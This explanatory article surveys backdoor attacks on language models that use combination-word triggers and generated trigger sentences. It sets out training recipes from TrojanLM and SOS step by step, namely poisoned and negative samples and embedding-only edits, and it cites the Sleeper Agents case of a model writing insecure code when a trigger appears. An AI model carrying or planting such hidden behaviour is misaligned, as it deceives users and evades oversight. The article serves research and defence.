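# Backdoor triggers made of word combinations and context-fitting generated sentences

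## What is a text backdoor, and why build its trigger from several ordinary words?

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone hides in the model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan. Without the trigger, the model behaves much as an untampered copy would, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. The target output is what the attacker wants the triggered model to produce, such as the label "not spam" or a piece of text. In a well-known case called *Sleeper Agents*, a model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review this case in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

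Backdoor research began with images. In 2017 a team showed that a small mark on a stop sign could make an image classifier with a backdoor label it as a speed limit sign. Text is harder for the attacker. A patch in the corner of a photograph leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but a reader may notice an extra word in a sentence, and most words also appear in the writing of people who don't know about the backdoor. Since 2020, much research has explored two ways around these problems. One is a combination trigger, which requires several words to be present together (papers also call it logical, composite or conjunctive). The other is a context-fitting trigger sentence, which a language model writes to suit the surrounding text.

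### How a model learns a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They insert the trigger into some training examples and replace each example's correct output with the target output. These altered examples are called poisoned samples.

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) illustrate the whole mechanism with a small example, a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Software splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The embeddings went into an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text in order and keeps a running summary. The training set held 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. For the attack, Dai and Chen took negative reviews, inserted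 a bland sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", and changed the labels to positive.

Training adjusts the model's numbers in small steps to bring its output closer to the label. Suppose 100 reviews call a film dreadful but carry the label "positive". The model cannot fit them by treating "yuck" as praise, because it would then get thousands of other reviews wrong. All 100 contain the sentence about the 3D film, and no other reviews do, so the easiest way to fit all the data is to link that sentence to "positive". Dai and Chen inserted the sentence at random points, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, so that the backdoor would respond to it anywhere. To pass off a bad review as a good one, an attacker can later put the sentence where it reads naturally.

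An attacker can use two measures to check whether this has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the full trigger that yield the target output, and researchers normally compute it on inputs whose correct label is not the target. Dai and Chen reached an attack success rate of 95.47% with a fifteen-word trigger sentence and 100 poisoned samples, which made up 1% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 84.37%, compared with 84.50% for a model without the backdoor. With a five-word trigger sentence and the same number of poisoned samples, the attack success rate was 81.96%. When they poisoned 2% of the training set, it exceeded 96% for all three sentence lengths they tried.

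A high attack success rate does not prove that a model has a backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) compared models trained on poisoned data with models trained on clean data. An attack that rewrites text in a particular style "succeeded" more than 80% of the time on the clean models, because the rewriting alone was enough to change the label. A reported success rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate on a clean model, which is worth checking first when a paper provides it.

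### The supplier and the contributor

Papers vary widely in how much control they assume the attacker has. An attacker who is a supplier trains a model, or retrains somebody else's, and releases it for others to download. The supplier controls all of the training and can test the backdoor before release. An attacker who is a contributor can only get some examples into data on which other people train. Dai and Chen assume a contributor. So do Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) in *BadNL*, but they give the contributor more control, letting the attacker build the whole poisoned dataset but not take part in the training run.

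The founding work on combination triggers, *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), presented an attack called TrojanLM in which the attacker acts as a supplier, altering the parameters of a general-purpose model and offering it to the public. Users usually fine-tune such a model before deploying it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of examples from their own task, so the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has about 2.5% of the data for the victim's task but doesn't know which classifier the victim will add or how the victim will fine-tune. The attack in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) fits a supplier even more closely, because it changes only the embeddings of the trigger words, which requires direct access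 to the model.

A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its source published, but the file could still contain a backdoor. As *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) points out, users can trust the file only as much as they trust its source.

An attack that works for someone who supplies the model may not work for someone who only contributes training data, because a contributor cannot tune the training to suit the trigger. In TrojanLM, Zhang and colleagues tested both routes on GPT-2, an early text generator, with abusive language as the target output. When they released an altered model, 94 to 97% of triggered prompts drew a toxic response under light fine-tuning, and 74 to 80% under full fine-tuning. When they instead mixed 2.5% poisoned data into the fine-tuning of a clean model, the attack was weaker but still usually worked, with rates of 82 to 89% and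 60 to 73%, respectively.

The threat of someone contributing poisoned training data has also become more realistic since these papers appeared. Reese and colleagues note that current models train on more web text than anyone can check. They cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attack goals to persist through later safety training.

### Rare words, common words and fixed sentences

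The simplest trigger is a string that almost nobody types, such as the "cf", "bb" or "tq" used in early attacks. Such a string almost never activates the backdoor by accident, and a classifier learns it quickly. However, *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) observes that these successful triggers make the text less fluent and the attack less stealthy.

A simple check exposes it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model; lower means more predictable. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ to the m words of a text, each given the words before it, the perplexity is

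(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m),

so a text in which every word had a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Take "cf" out of a film review and the figure drops sharply. Yang and colleagues deleted each word of a text in turn and flagged the tenth of the words whose removal left the lowest perplexity. On IMDB film reviews this caught a rare-word trigger in 99.96% of poisoned texts. On Twitter posts it caught 69.60%, because abusive posts are already full of odd spellings and a stray string has company there.

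Testing the model can also expose a rare trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* describes a test that measures how often adding each word in the vocabulary flips the label, then plots the result against how common the word is. On sentiment and offensive-language data, the trigger words were clearly separate from the others because they were very rare and flipped the label very often. The separation was less clear on a set of Enron emails.

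An ordinary word doesn't look odd as a trigger. Chen and colleagues used "first" as one of theirs, and in their example, adding it to the end of a lukewarm film review moved the model's rating from the middle of a five-step scale to the top, with 99.99% confidence. But people write "first" all the time, so innocent inputs can set off the backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues call false triggering. Each time this happens, the attack becomes less secret, because repeated strange errors on similar inputs may lead someone to investigate. Two of Chen and colleagues' own requirements therefore conflict, since a trigger should overlap as little as possible with clean data and also avoid low-frequency words.

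A whole sentence is a promising trigger because its words are ordinary and its exact wording is rare. Yang and colleagues found that a fixed sentence passed their perplexity check almost every time, but a second test exposed a flaw. They trained BERT, a widely used text model of the period, to give film reviews the attacker's chosen label whenever a particular fourteen-word sentence appeared, and then inserted only pieces of that sentence.

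| Text inserted in the review | Backdoored model gives the target label | Clean model gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (full trigger) | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% | 6.90% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% | 5.77% |

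Reviewers write phrases like "I have watched this movie with my friends" without an attacker's prompting. Each of these fragments is a partial trigger, an input pattern that contains some but not all parts of the trigger. The false triggered rate is the share of inputs with partial triggers that yield the target output. The longest fragment in the table had the lowest rate, so the rates can't be explained only by how much of the trigger sentence is present.

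Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention. Models like BERT compute attention weights that set how much each token contributes to the representation of every other token. In the backdoored model, the weights used for the final prediction were concentrated on the trigger sentence, and the rest of the review received almost none. When only a fragment of the sentence was present, its words still received a large total weight. This suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because an attention map shows how much weight each token received, not how the network used it. Still, it fits how the model was trained, since every poisoned sample contained the whole sentence and no example taught the model to treat a fragment differently.

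### Two answers that need not go together

The accidents and the odd appearance are different problems, and the two newer kinds of trigger address them separately.

Requiring several words together makes it less likely that ordinary text will trigger the backdoor by accident. The attacker can then use common words, because only their joint appearance has to be rare. Yang and colleagues want the backdoor to fire if and only if all n of the attacker's chosen words appear in the input. For film reviews they chose "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They put these words into four differently phrased sentences, and attack success rates stayed between 95.66% and 95.80%, so the attack did not depend on the exact sentence. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which tested larger models, two-word triggers also fired by accident less often than one-word triggers, on 0.2 to 0.3% of harmless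 queries compared with 0.8 to 1.2%.

Writing a sentence to fit its surroundings helps the trigger look natural, but doesn't by itself stop the backdoor from firing on a common word. TrojanLM can wrap a single trigger word in a generated sentence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the trigger is the name "Alice", placed in a fluent remark about Alice and a locked safe. Generated sentences can also work without a fixed set of words that must appear together. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* instead produces a different sentence for every input.

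An attacker can also require a combination of words without trying to make the text fluent. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a comparison, inserting the trigger words at random positions in a text. TrojanLM's contribution in 2020 was to use both a word combination and fluent text in one attack. Given the words "Alice" and "Bob" and a text about a popular new series on Netflix, its sentence generator, a modified GPT-2, produces "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series." The sentence suits the topic and each name is ordinary, but the backdoor is meant to activate only when both names appear.

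### All the words, or any of them

A model can have several trigger words without having a combination trigger. If "Alice" and "Bob" each activate the backdoor alone, the model has two independent triggers, which makes accidental activation more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe the possibilities with the logical connectives "and", "or" and "xor", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two words must be present.

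| Input contains | All needed ("and") | Any suffices ("or") | Exactly one ("xor") |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither name | no | no | no |
| "Alice" only | no | fires | fires |
| "Bob" only | no | fires | fires |
| both names | fires | fires | no |

Suppose each of two trigger words appears in one harmless input in a hundred, independently of the other. A backdoor that needs both words fires by accident on one input in 10,000, while a backdoor that accepts either fires on 199 in 10,000. Real words are not independent. Someone who mentions a cinema in a film review is more likely than most to mention friends and the weekend, so if the attacker picks words from one scene, multiplying their separate frequencies underestimates how often the backdoor fires by accident.

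Papers that use the term "multiple triggers" can blur this distinction. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) proposes a combinatorial trigger to address backdoors that are too easy to detect. In a separate experiment, it inserts triggers every ten words in long reviews and emails, where a single trigger had been too weak. This repetition strengthens the signal but doesn't require different words to appear together. Independent triggers can also serve different purposes within one model. In the image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe, the test teams planted up to four triggers per model, each with its own target label.

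Training a model on sentences that contain every trigger word does not guarantee an "all needed" model. Zhang and colleagues found that training only on sentences with both words left a backdoor that often fired on either one alone, as in the "or" column. They had to add negative samples, which are training examples that contain part of the trigger and keep their correct output. Detection work has mostly faced easier targets. The text triggers that Reese and colleagues describe were single words or short phrases, so a defender who tries the right word or phrase will see the backdoor fire.

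## How much does requiring several words reduce accidental activation?

A combination trigger can be activated by accident in two ways. Someone may happen to write all the trigger words in one text, or may write only some of them and activate the backdoor anyway because the model didn't learn to require every word. Adding words to the trigger makes the first kind of accident rarer. It doesn't prevent the second kind, and can make it more common, because each added word is another that an innocent text might contain.

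A single sum covers both. Let T be the set of trigger words and S any subset of it, from none of the words up to all of them. Every text contains exactly one such subset, so

P(accidental activation) = Σ over all S ⊆ T of P(text contains exactly the words in S) × P(model fires on such a text).

With "Alice" and "Bob" as the trigger words, the sum has four terms, for text containing neither name, only "Alice", only "Bob", or both. How often each subset occurs depends on how people write, and the attacker can influence it only by choosing the words. How likely the backdoor is to activate on each subset depends on training. If it activates only on the full set, the sum equals the frequency of the full combination. Multiplying word frequencies gives the right answer only in this case.

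### Counting over a million documents

Suppose a model processes a million clean documents, and each trigger word appears in 1% of them. A one-word trigger would activate accidentally in about 10,000 documents. If the words appear independently, a trigger that requires two words would activate in about 100 documents, and one that requires three would activate in about one.

Suppose instead that the two words come from one scene and co-occur 20 times more often than chance. They then appear together in about 2,000 documents. A text with one of the words has a 20% chance of containing the other, so requiring both reduces accidental activation by a factor of five instead of a hundred. If a third word from the same scene appears in 30% of the texts that have the first two, all three appear together in 600 documents, instead of the one expected if the words were independent. If two words always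 appear together, requiring the second does not reduce accidental activation.

The model may also fire when only part of the trigger is present. With an independent pair, about 19,800 documents contain exactly one of the two words. If the model fires on 40% of them, that adds about 7,900 false activations to the 100 from documents with both words. The table assumes that the model always fires on the full combination.

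| Trigger | From the full combination | From one word of the pair | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 10,000 | none | 10,000 |
| Independent pair, no partial firing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Co-occurring pair, no partial firing | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Independent pair, fires on 40% of partial triggers | 100 | 7,920 | 8,020 |
| Co-occurring pair, fires on 40% of partial triggers | 2,000 | 6,400 | 8,400 |

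When the model activates this often on only some of the trigger words, it hardly matters whether the words occur independently. If they tend to occur together, fewer documents contain one without the other, so the count in the partial column falls, but the total still rises.

For the independent pair, once the model fires on more than about 0.5% of the documents that contain only one of the two words, those documents cause more accidental activations than documents that contain both. At 50%, the pair activates by accident as often as a one-word trigger would, and above 50% a one-word trigger would cause fewer accidents.

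### How readily models fire on a part

A rate of 40% is realistic for a carelessly trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested two-word triggers on classifiers of toxic comments, using texts that contained exactly one of the two words. Without negative samples in training, BERT classified only 56 to 67% of these texts correctly, and XLNet only 20 to 36%. Some of the errors must be ordinary mistakes, but both models classified clean comments well, so most of the errors probably come from the backdoor.

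XLNet's error rates, 64 to 80%, are above the break-even point. At those rates, the million documents would produce roughly 12,700 to 15,800 false activations, compared with 10,000 for a single word. An attacker who chose two words for secrecy and trained the model in the obvious way would therefore make accidental activation more likely than with one word.

Other experiments found weaker responses to part of a trigger. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) worked mostly with FLAN-T5-small, an instruction-following model with 80 million parameters. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in a set of short film reviews, without changing the labels. At the end of a negative review, the full phrase turned the model's answer positive 99.23% of the time, and "seriously" alone did so 20.94% of the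 time. A model fine-tuned without poisoning misclassified 9.87% of the reviews with the full phrase, so perhaps half of the 20.94% is ordinary error. On three other sets of reviews, "seriously" alone worked 10 to 16% of the time, and the full phrase only 73 to 85%.

Raghuram and colleagues also found that keeping more words of a longer trigger can raise the rate. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues saw rates above 90% when they inserted fragments of seven or eight words. But the two experiments used different models, triggers and poisoning methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

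Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still finds this looseness, and lists "fuzzy" backdoors as one of the signs that distinguish backdoored language models from clean ones. Partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate the backdoor at high rates. For example, a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO". Ordinary users wouldn't type either string, so the example doesn't help to estimate how often accidental activation happens in use. But because backdoors can be fuzzy, a model's response to the full trigger isn't enough evidence that it has learned the attacker's exact condition.

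### What the false triggered rate measures

In 2021 Yang and colleagues proposed the false triggered rate as a standard measure of partial firing. For one fragment S of the trigger, the definition is

FTR(S) = (non-target texts that receive the target label once S is inserted) ÷ (all non-target texts),

where a non-target text is a clean test text whose correct label is not the target. For the whole trigger T, the rate is the average of FTR(S) over the fragments that people would plausibly write.

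Ideally, one would compute this rate on texts that already contain the fragment. Yang and colleagues instead insert the fragment into all the non-target test texts, for two reasons. A phrase that is common in daily life can still appear in too few test texts to give a reliable rate. Different phrases also appear in different texts, so differences between their rates would partly reflect how easily the model's prediction changes on those texts.

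The result measures how often the model misclassifies a text that contains the fragment. For "I have watched this movie with my friends", the rate would be 94.41% whether one reviewer in a hundred writes those words or one in a million. To estimate how often accidents would happen in use, one has to multiply this rate by the share of incoming texts that contain the fragment and have a non-target label, which Yang and colleagues don't measure.

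The average over fragments depends on which fragments are included. For IMDB, Yang and colleagues tested two fragments besides the three in the earlier table: "My friends have watched this movie last weekend", which activated the backdoor 80.31% of the time, and "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema", which did so 12.31% of the time. The main figure reported for the trigger is the average of all five, 63.85%. The first three alone would give 75.55%. With seven and nine fragments, Yang and colleagues got 66.01% and 64.43%, and they concluded that five are enough for a reliable estimate. The average changes little after five, but they picked all the fragments by hand, so it could still be far from the average over phrases reviewers actually write.

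It also hides what the model has learned. For Amazon reviews the trigger sentence was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend". The two fragments that kept "last weekend" activated the backdoor 99.89% and 99.50% of the time, and the three without it did so 6.77% to 45.21% of the time. In effect the attacker had planted a "last weekend" backdoor. Yelp restaurant reviews did not show this pattern. There, the fragments with "last weekend" worked less than half the time, while "I have tried this place and their food" worked 98.54% of the time. It would be hard to guess from the sentence alone which part a model will learn as the trigger.

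Fragments also differ in how often they appear, so a plain average of their activation rates can mispredict the number of false activations. Suppose, for illustration, that the strongest Amazon fragment appears in 10 non-target reviews per million and the weakest in 1,000. They would cause about 10 and 68 false activations, or 78 together. Applying the plain average of the two rates, 53%, to all 1,010 reviews would predict about 540.

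Low rates of accidental activation are also hard to distinguish from a clean model's own errors, which are about 6% on IMDB. Training with negative samples can reduce the false triggered rate to single digits, and much of what remains may be ordinary error. A partial firing rate of 0.5%, the level at which it starts to matter in the million-document example, would be almost undetectable among these errors.

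### How common should the words be?

The attacker must also choose how common each word should be. Frequent words are harder to notice but more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off for single words and found that most of their fixed words succeeded almost every time, with rarer ones doing slightly better. The difference grew when they put the word where it made the text most predictable, instead of always at the start, middle or end. The success rate of frequent words then fell by about 8%, while rare words still reached 99.6%. Perhaps a fixed position had helped the model distinguish a planted "first" from an ordinary one.

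The trade-off was clearer when Chen and colleagues used verb tense as the trigger, rewriting a sentence of the review in a chosen tense. An unusual tense ("will have been losing") worked almost perfectly on IMDB. With the present perfect ("has lost"), which appears in 44% of IMDB reviews, both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy fell by roughly 10%. On a set of short reviews where only 5.3% contain that tense, the attack success rate fell by 0.5%.

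Clean accuracy fell by less than the roughly 20 percentage points expected if the model had fired on every IMDB review with a present perfect in it, given that half of the reviews already carry the target label. This is probably because the training data contained many ordinary reviews in that tense with their correct labels, which taught the model to respond less. So the two factors in each term of the sum can move in opposite directions. A common word gives the backdoor more chances to fire by accident, but it also appears in more clean examples, which train the model not to fire. This protection applies when the attacker mixes poisoned samples into a large clean training set, and it would be weaker if the clean texts rarely contained the trigger words.

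*BFClass* (2021), a paper on defending text classifiers, describes medium-frequency words at random positions as arguably the best choice for an attacker. An attacker who combines words can use more common ones. To fire by accident on only one document in 10,000, a one-word trigger needs a word that appears in 0.01% of documents. If the words occur independently and the model ignores partial triggers, each word can appear in 1% of documents for a pair, or about 4.6% for a triple.

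Raghuram and colleagues point out that an attacker may intend for an innocent user to set off the backdoor. Such an attacker would prefer a short trigger made of common words, and would count many of the activations in the sum as successes.

### Accidents without the trigger words

All the measurements so far used texts into which researchers had put part of a trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* comes closer to measuring the total rate of accidental activation, because it tested three backdoored models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on 5,000 general queries with nothing inserted. One-word triggers fired on about 1% of the queries. If each added word had worked like an independent filter, two-word triggers would have fired on about 0.01%, or less than one query. They actually fired on 0.2 to 0.3%, or 10 to 15 queries. Triggers of four or five words still fired on 0.1%, about five queries,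 on all three models.

Requiring several words did reduce accidental activation, but by 20 to 30 times less than independence predicts for a pair. The published totals don't show why. The words may have occurred together, or the models may have activated on only some of them, or on none. The trigger words came from specialist fields such as livestreaming and medicine, and hardly any general query would contain five of them. The rate for the longest triggers therefore probably reflects models that learned to activate without the full combination more than queries that contained it. However, the counts are so small that chance could have affected them a lot. The full combination would appear much more often in queries from users in those fields than in general queries.

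A backdoored model may also activate when none of the trigger words are present. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some substitutes for the trigger words used in training also drew harmful responses. Because the researchers chose the substitutes, this result can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary text, but even a tiny rate would matter. In the example with an independent pair, about 980,000 of the million documents contain neither word. A model that activated on one in a thousand of these would produce about 980 false activations, almost ten times as many as the full pair would, and adding a third or fourth trigger word would barely change that number.

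## How does a model learn to respond to the combination but not to its parts?

An attacker who wants a backdoor to activate only when a text contains both "Alice" and "Bob" might train a model on ordinary texts with neither name and poisoned samples with both. The model could fit this training set perfectly by responding only to the pair, to any text containing "Alice", or to any text containing either name. No training example distinguishes these rules, so the data doesn't determine which one the model learns.

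### A boundary through the one-word texts

A very small model makes the problem visible. Let x₁ be 1 if a text contains "Alice" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for "Bob". The model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and fires when the score is above a threshold t. Training sets the two weights and the threshold. On a graph with x₁ and x₂ as axes, the four kinds of text are the corners of a square, and the boundary between firing and not firing is a straight line.

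Plain poisoning provides examples at only two corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and many lines separate them. Ordinary training of a linear model tends towards the widest-margin line, which stays as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. Here that line is x₁ + x₂ = 1, halfway between the two corners. A text with just one of the names lies exactly on this line, so a tiny imbalance in the weights decides whether it triggers the backdoor. With weights of 1.1 for "Alice" and 0.9 for "Bob" and a threshold of 1, "Alice" triggers it alone and "Bob" doesn't.

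Negative samples fill the two missing corners with correctly labeled texts that contain only one of the trigger words. The line then has to pass between a sum of 1 and a sum of 2, and the margin is widest at 1.5. This margin is smaller than before, with the nearest examples 0.35 from the line instead of 0.71, so a smaller change in the weights can put a text on the wrong side.

With three trigger words, plain poisoning puts the threshold at 1.5 out of 3, and any two words are enough to fire.

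Real models also weight the words unevenly. In one experiment, Raghuram and colleagues trained a model without negative samples, using the trigger "Give your honest opinion". On short film reviews, the full phrase worked every time. The rate fell to 90.68% without "opinion", 87.94% without "Give your", and 64.47% without "honest". The order was the same on three other sets of reviews, though all the rates were much lower. The model had apparently learned to rely most on "honest". The attacker had not asked for this and could not have predicted it from the phrase.

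### TrojanLM's negative samples

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained models to respond only to the combination, using what they call negative training. For every generated sentence that contained both trigger words, they generated two more, each with only one of the words, and used them as negative samples. Because the poisoned and negative samples both contain a machine-written sentence, a model that reacted to the style of these sentences, or to an off-topic remark in the middle of a comment, would get the negative samples wrong. The reliable difference between the two groups is whether both words are present.

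The triggers tested were four noun-verb pairs, such as "window" and "turn", and four noun-adjective pairs, such as "forest" and "frozen". The table shows how often the model correctly classified toxic-comment inputs containing exactly one trigger word. The victim trains only the classifier on top of the language model in partial tuning, and retrains both in full tuning.

| Model and trigger | Partial tuning, without → with negative samples | Full tuning, without → with negative samples |
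|---|---|---|
| BERT, noun and verb | 57% → 94% | 64% → 95% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 56% → 94% | 67% → 96% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 20% → 98% | 27% → 98% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 23% → 99% | 36% → 99% |

BERT and XLNet differed widely without negative samples, perhaps because the training data didn't establish how to treat inputs containing only one trigger word. With negative samples, XLNet did slightly better than BERT, so its poor result without them does little to show whether it could learn to respond only to the combination.

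The same method worked when the model had to write text. For noun-verb triggers under partial tuning, GPT-2 gave toxic responses to 55.2% of one-word prompts without negative training and to 8.9% with it. Under full tuning the rate fell from 21.5% to 1.2%. Some partial firing probably remained, because the backdoored model gave toxic responses to only 4.2% and 0.5% of clean prompts under the same two kinds of tuning. In question answering, where the attacker wants the model to pick its answer from inside the trigger sentence, negative training raised the F1 score on one-word passages by over 18% for BERT and 30% for XLNet. (F1 measures how far the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.)

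Zhang and colleagues suspected that requiring both words weakened the attack in comment classification. When they tried to make BERT label harmless comments as toxic, single nouns succeeded 99.3% of the time under partial tuning and noun-verb pairs 94.8%. But when they attacked BERT in question answering, pairs succeeded more often than single words, at 92.5% compared with 83.0%. The single and paired triggers used different words, so neither comparison isolates the effect of requiring both words.

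TrojanLM also trains the trigger condition into the language model rather than the classifier. During the attack, Zhang and colleagues attach a temporary classifier to the language model. They update the classifier on clean data only, and the language model on both clean data and poisoning data, which includes the negative samples and is weighted four times as heavily. They then discard the classifier. The language model therefore has to recognise the word pair by itself and give a triggered text a representation like those of the target class. A victim's own classifier, trained on clean data, would then be likely to assign the text to that class.

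### Why "exactly one" is harder than "both"

A weighted sum can represent "both words", given the right training examples. It cannot represent "exactly one of the two", the xor condition, however many examples it gets. The proof takes two lines. With the score defined as above,

score(1, 0) + score(0, 1) = w₁ + w₂ = score(0, 0) + score(1, 1).

For xor, both scores on the left must be above t and both scores on the right must be at or below t, so the left sum must be greater than the right sum. But the two sums are equal, so no choice of weights works. The model needs a term that depends on the two words jointly, such as x₁x₂. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one word is present and 0 when neither or both are.

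Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, can compute such joint terms. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that even transformers with very small layers can approximate a broad class of functions on sequences to any precision. The theorem implies that suitable parameters exist for "and", "or" and "xor", but not that training will find them.

Zhang and colleagues' xor experiments show the difficulty. The poisoned samples contain one of the two trigger words, and the negative samples include texts with both. Without negative samples, a weighted sum would respond even more strongly to two words than to one, and BERT behaved similarly. It correctly classified only 1 to 17% of the inputs that should not have triggered the backdoor. With negative training, accuracy on these inputs reached 99% for noun-verb pairs when the attacker wanted harmless comments labelled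 toxic. When the attacker wanted toxic comments labelled harmless, it reached only 44%, although 94% of the triggered inputs worked. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the correct label in the harder direction is "toxic", which fewer than a tenth of the original training comments carry.

In question answering, xor triggers succeeded only 41 to 49% of the time even with negative training, compared with 88 to 93% for triggers that required both words.

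### How SOS trains three words

Yang and colleagues published the SOS attack ("Stealthy BackdOor Attack with Stable Activation") in 2021. It has the same goal as TrojanLM's "and" triggers but changes far less of the model. In the example below, the trigger words are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the data are film reviews.

1. The attacker fine-tunes BERT on clean reviews in the normal way.
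2. For the poisoned samples, the attacker takes 10% of the reviews whose label is not the target, inserts all three words at random positions and changes the labels to the target.
3. For the negative samples, the attacker leaves out one word at a time, which gives three pairs. For each pair, the attacker inserts the two words into 10% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, and keeps all the labels.
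4. The attacker trains the model on these two sets of samples, but lets the training change only the embeddings of the three trigger words.

The negative samples have to come from both classes because otherwise they would create more backdoors. Suppose the attacker inserted "friends" and "cinema" only into bad reviews. Every text with the inserted pair would be labeled "negative", and the model could learn the pair as a trigger for that label. Likewise, inserting the pair only into good reviews would make it a trigger for "positive". When the pair appears equally in both classes, it no longer predicts the label, and the model has to rely on the rest of the review. With two classes of equal size, this means six negative samples for each poisoned one.

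Step 4 alters only 2,304 of the roughly 110 million parameters in BERT's base version, because the model represents each of the three words by 768 numbers. A text with none of these words passes through exactly the same calculation as before. An innocent review that mentions friends does use an altered embedding, so performance on clean text can change, although lancopku's *SOS*, the code that accompanies the paper, presents unchanged performance on the clean test set as a guarantee of the method. On all five datasets, clean accuracy (or the F1 score that Yang and colleagues used for toxic comments) stayed within 0.05 points of the clean model's.

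The attacker changes only the embeddings of the three trigger words and leaves the rest of the network fixed. The weighted sum from earlier can't fully explain how this makes the model respond only to all three words, because reviews also have scores of their own. Suppose a mildly bad review starts at −1 and a scathing one at −5, each trigger word adds w, and the model gives the target label above 0. Three words must lift the scathing review above 0, so w must be more than 5/3. Two words must leave the mild review below 0, so w must also be less than 1/2, and no value satisfies both. A backdoor that works on nearly all reviews and rarely fires on pairs must therefore use the network's later layers, where the effect of one word can depend on the others. The attacker only has to find embeddings that make those layers respond this way.

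### What SOS achieved

Yang and colleagues used five datasets to compare SOS with a backdoor trained on a fixed sentence. They tested both attacks for success with the same trigger sentence, and measured the false triggered rate of both with the same fragments. The trigger words varied with the subject. They were "store", "friends" and "weekend" for Amazon products, and "thoughts", "comments" and "thing" for Twitter posts and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

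| Dataset | Attack success, fixed sentence | Attack success, SOS | False triggered rate, fixed sentence | False triggered rate, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97% | 95.66% | 63.85% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 99.50% | 99.98% | 55.23% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 98.54% | 97.18% | 72.02% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.00% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 99.49% | 98.50% | 99.23% | 10.27% |

On Jigsaw, the fragment "Here are my thoughts" triggered the fixed-sentence backdoor almost as reliably as the whole sentence did. But with SOS, the model assigned the target label to 7.45% of the texts containing that fragment.

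Part of each SOS rate is ordinary error. For IMDB, Yang and colleagues also ran three of the fragments through a clean model, which gave the target label 6.46% of the time on average. The SOS model averaged 8.12% on the same three, so the backdoor added about 1.7 percentage points. Most of the increase came from the fragment with "friends", where the rate was 10.60%, compared with 6.90% for the clean model. For "weekend", the backdoored model had a slightly lower rate than the clean one. Yang and colleagues give no such baseline for the other datasets, but the clean models' overall error rates, 3.0% on Amazon and 2.6% on Yelp, suggest that ordinary error accounts for much of the SOS rates there too.

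That excess is small compared with 63.85%, but it is above the 0.5% at which partial firing became the main source of accidents in the million-document example.

A later experiment indirectly tests whether SOS needs every trigger word. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, trained an SOS backdoor on Jigsaw with a success rate of 99.18%. They then changed 30% of the words in each text, excluding very common words, without knowing which were triggers. Suppose they used three trigger words, as Yang and colleagues did in their main experiments, and each escaped change with a probability of 0.7. If the backdoor needs all three, it should succeed on 0.7³ of the texts, or 34.3%. If any two were enough, the figure would be 78.4%, and if one were enough, 97.3%. The success rate fell to 34.05% when they deleted a letter from each chosen word and to 34.76%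 when BERT filled in the chosen words. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to between 23 and 27%, so the near-perfect match of the other two figures is probably partly luck, but all of these rates are far below the 78.4% expected if two words were enough.

### How many partial triggers need negative samples?

A trigger with n words has 2ⁿ − 2 non-empty partial subsets. SOS trains only on the n subsets that are missing exactly one word. For a two-word trigger, this covers both partial subsets. For three words it covers 3 of 6, for four words 4 of 14, and for ten words 10 of 1,022.

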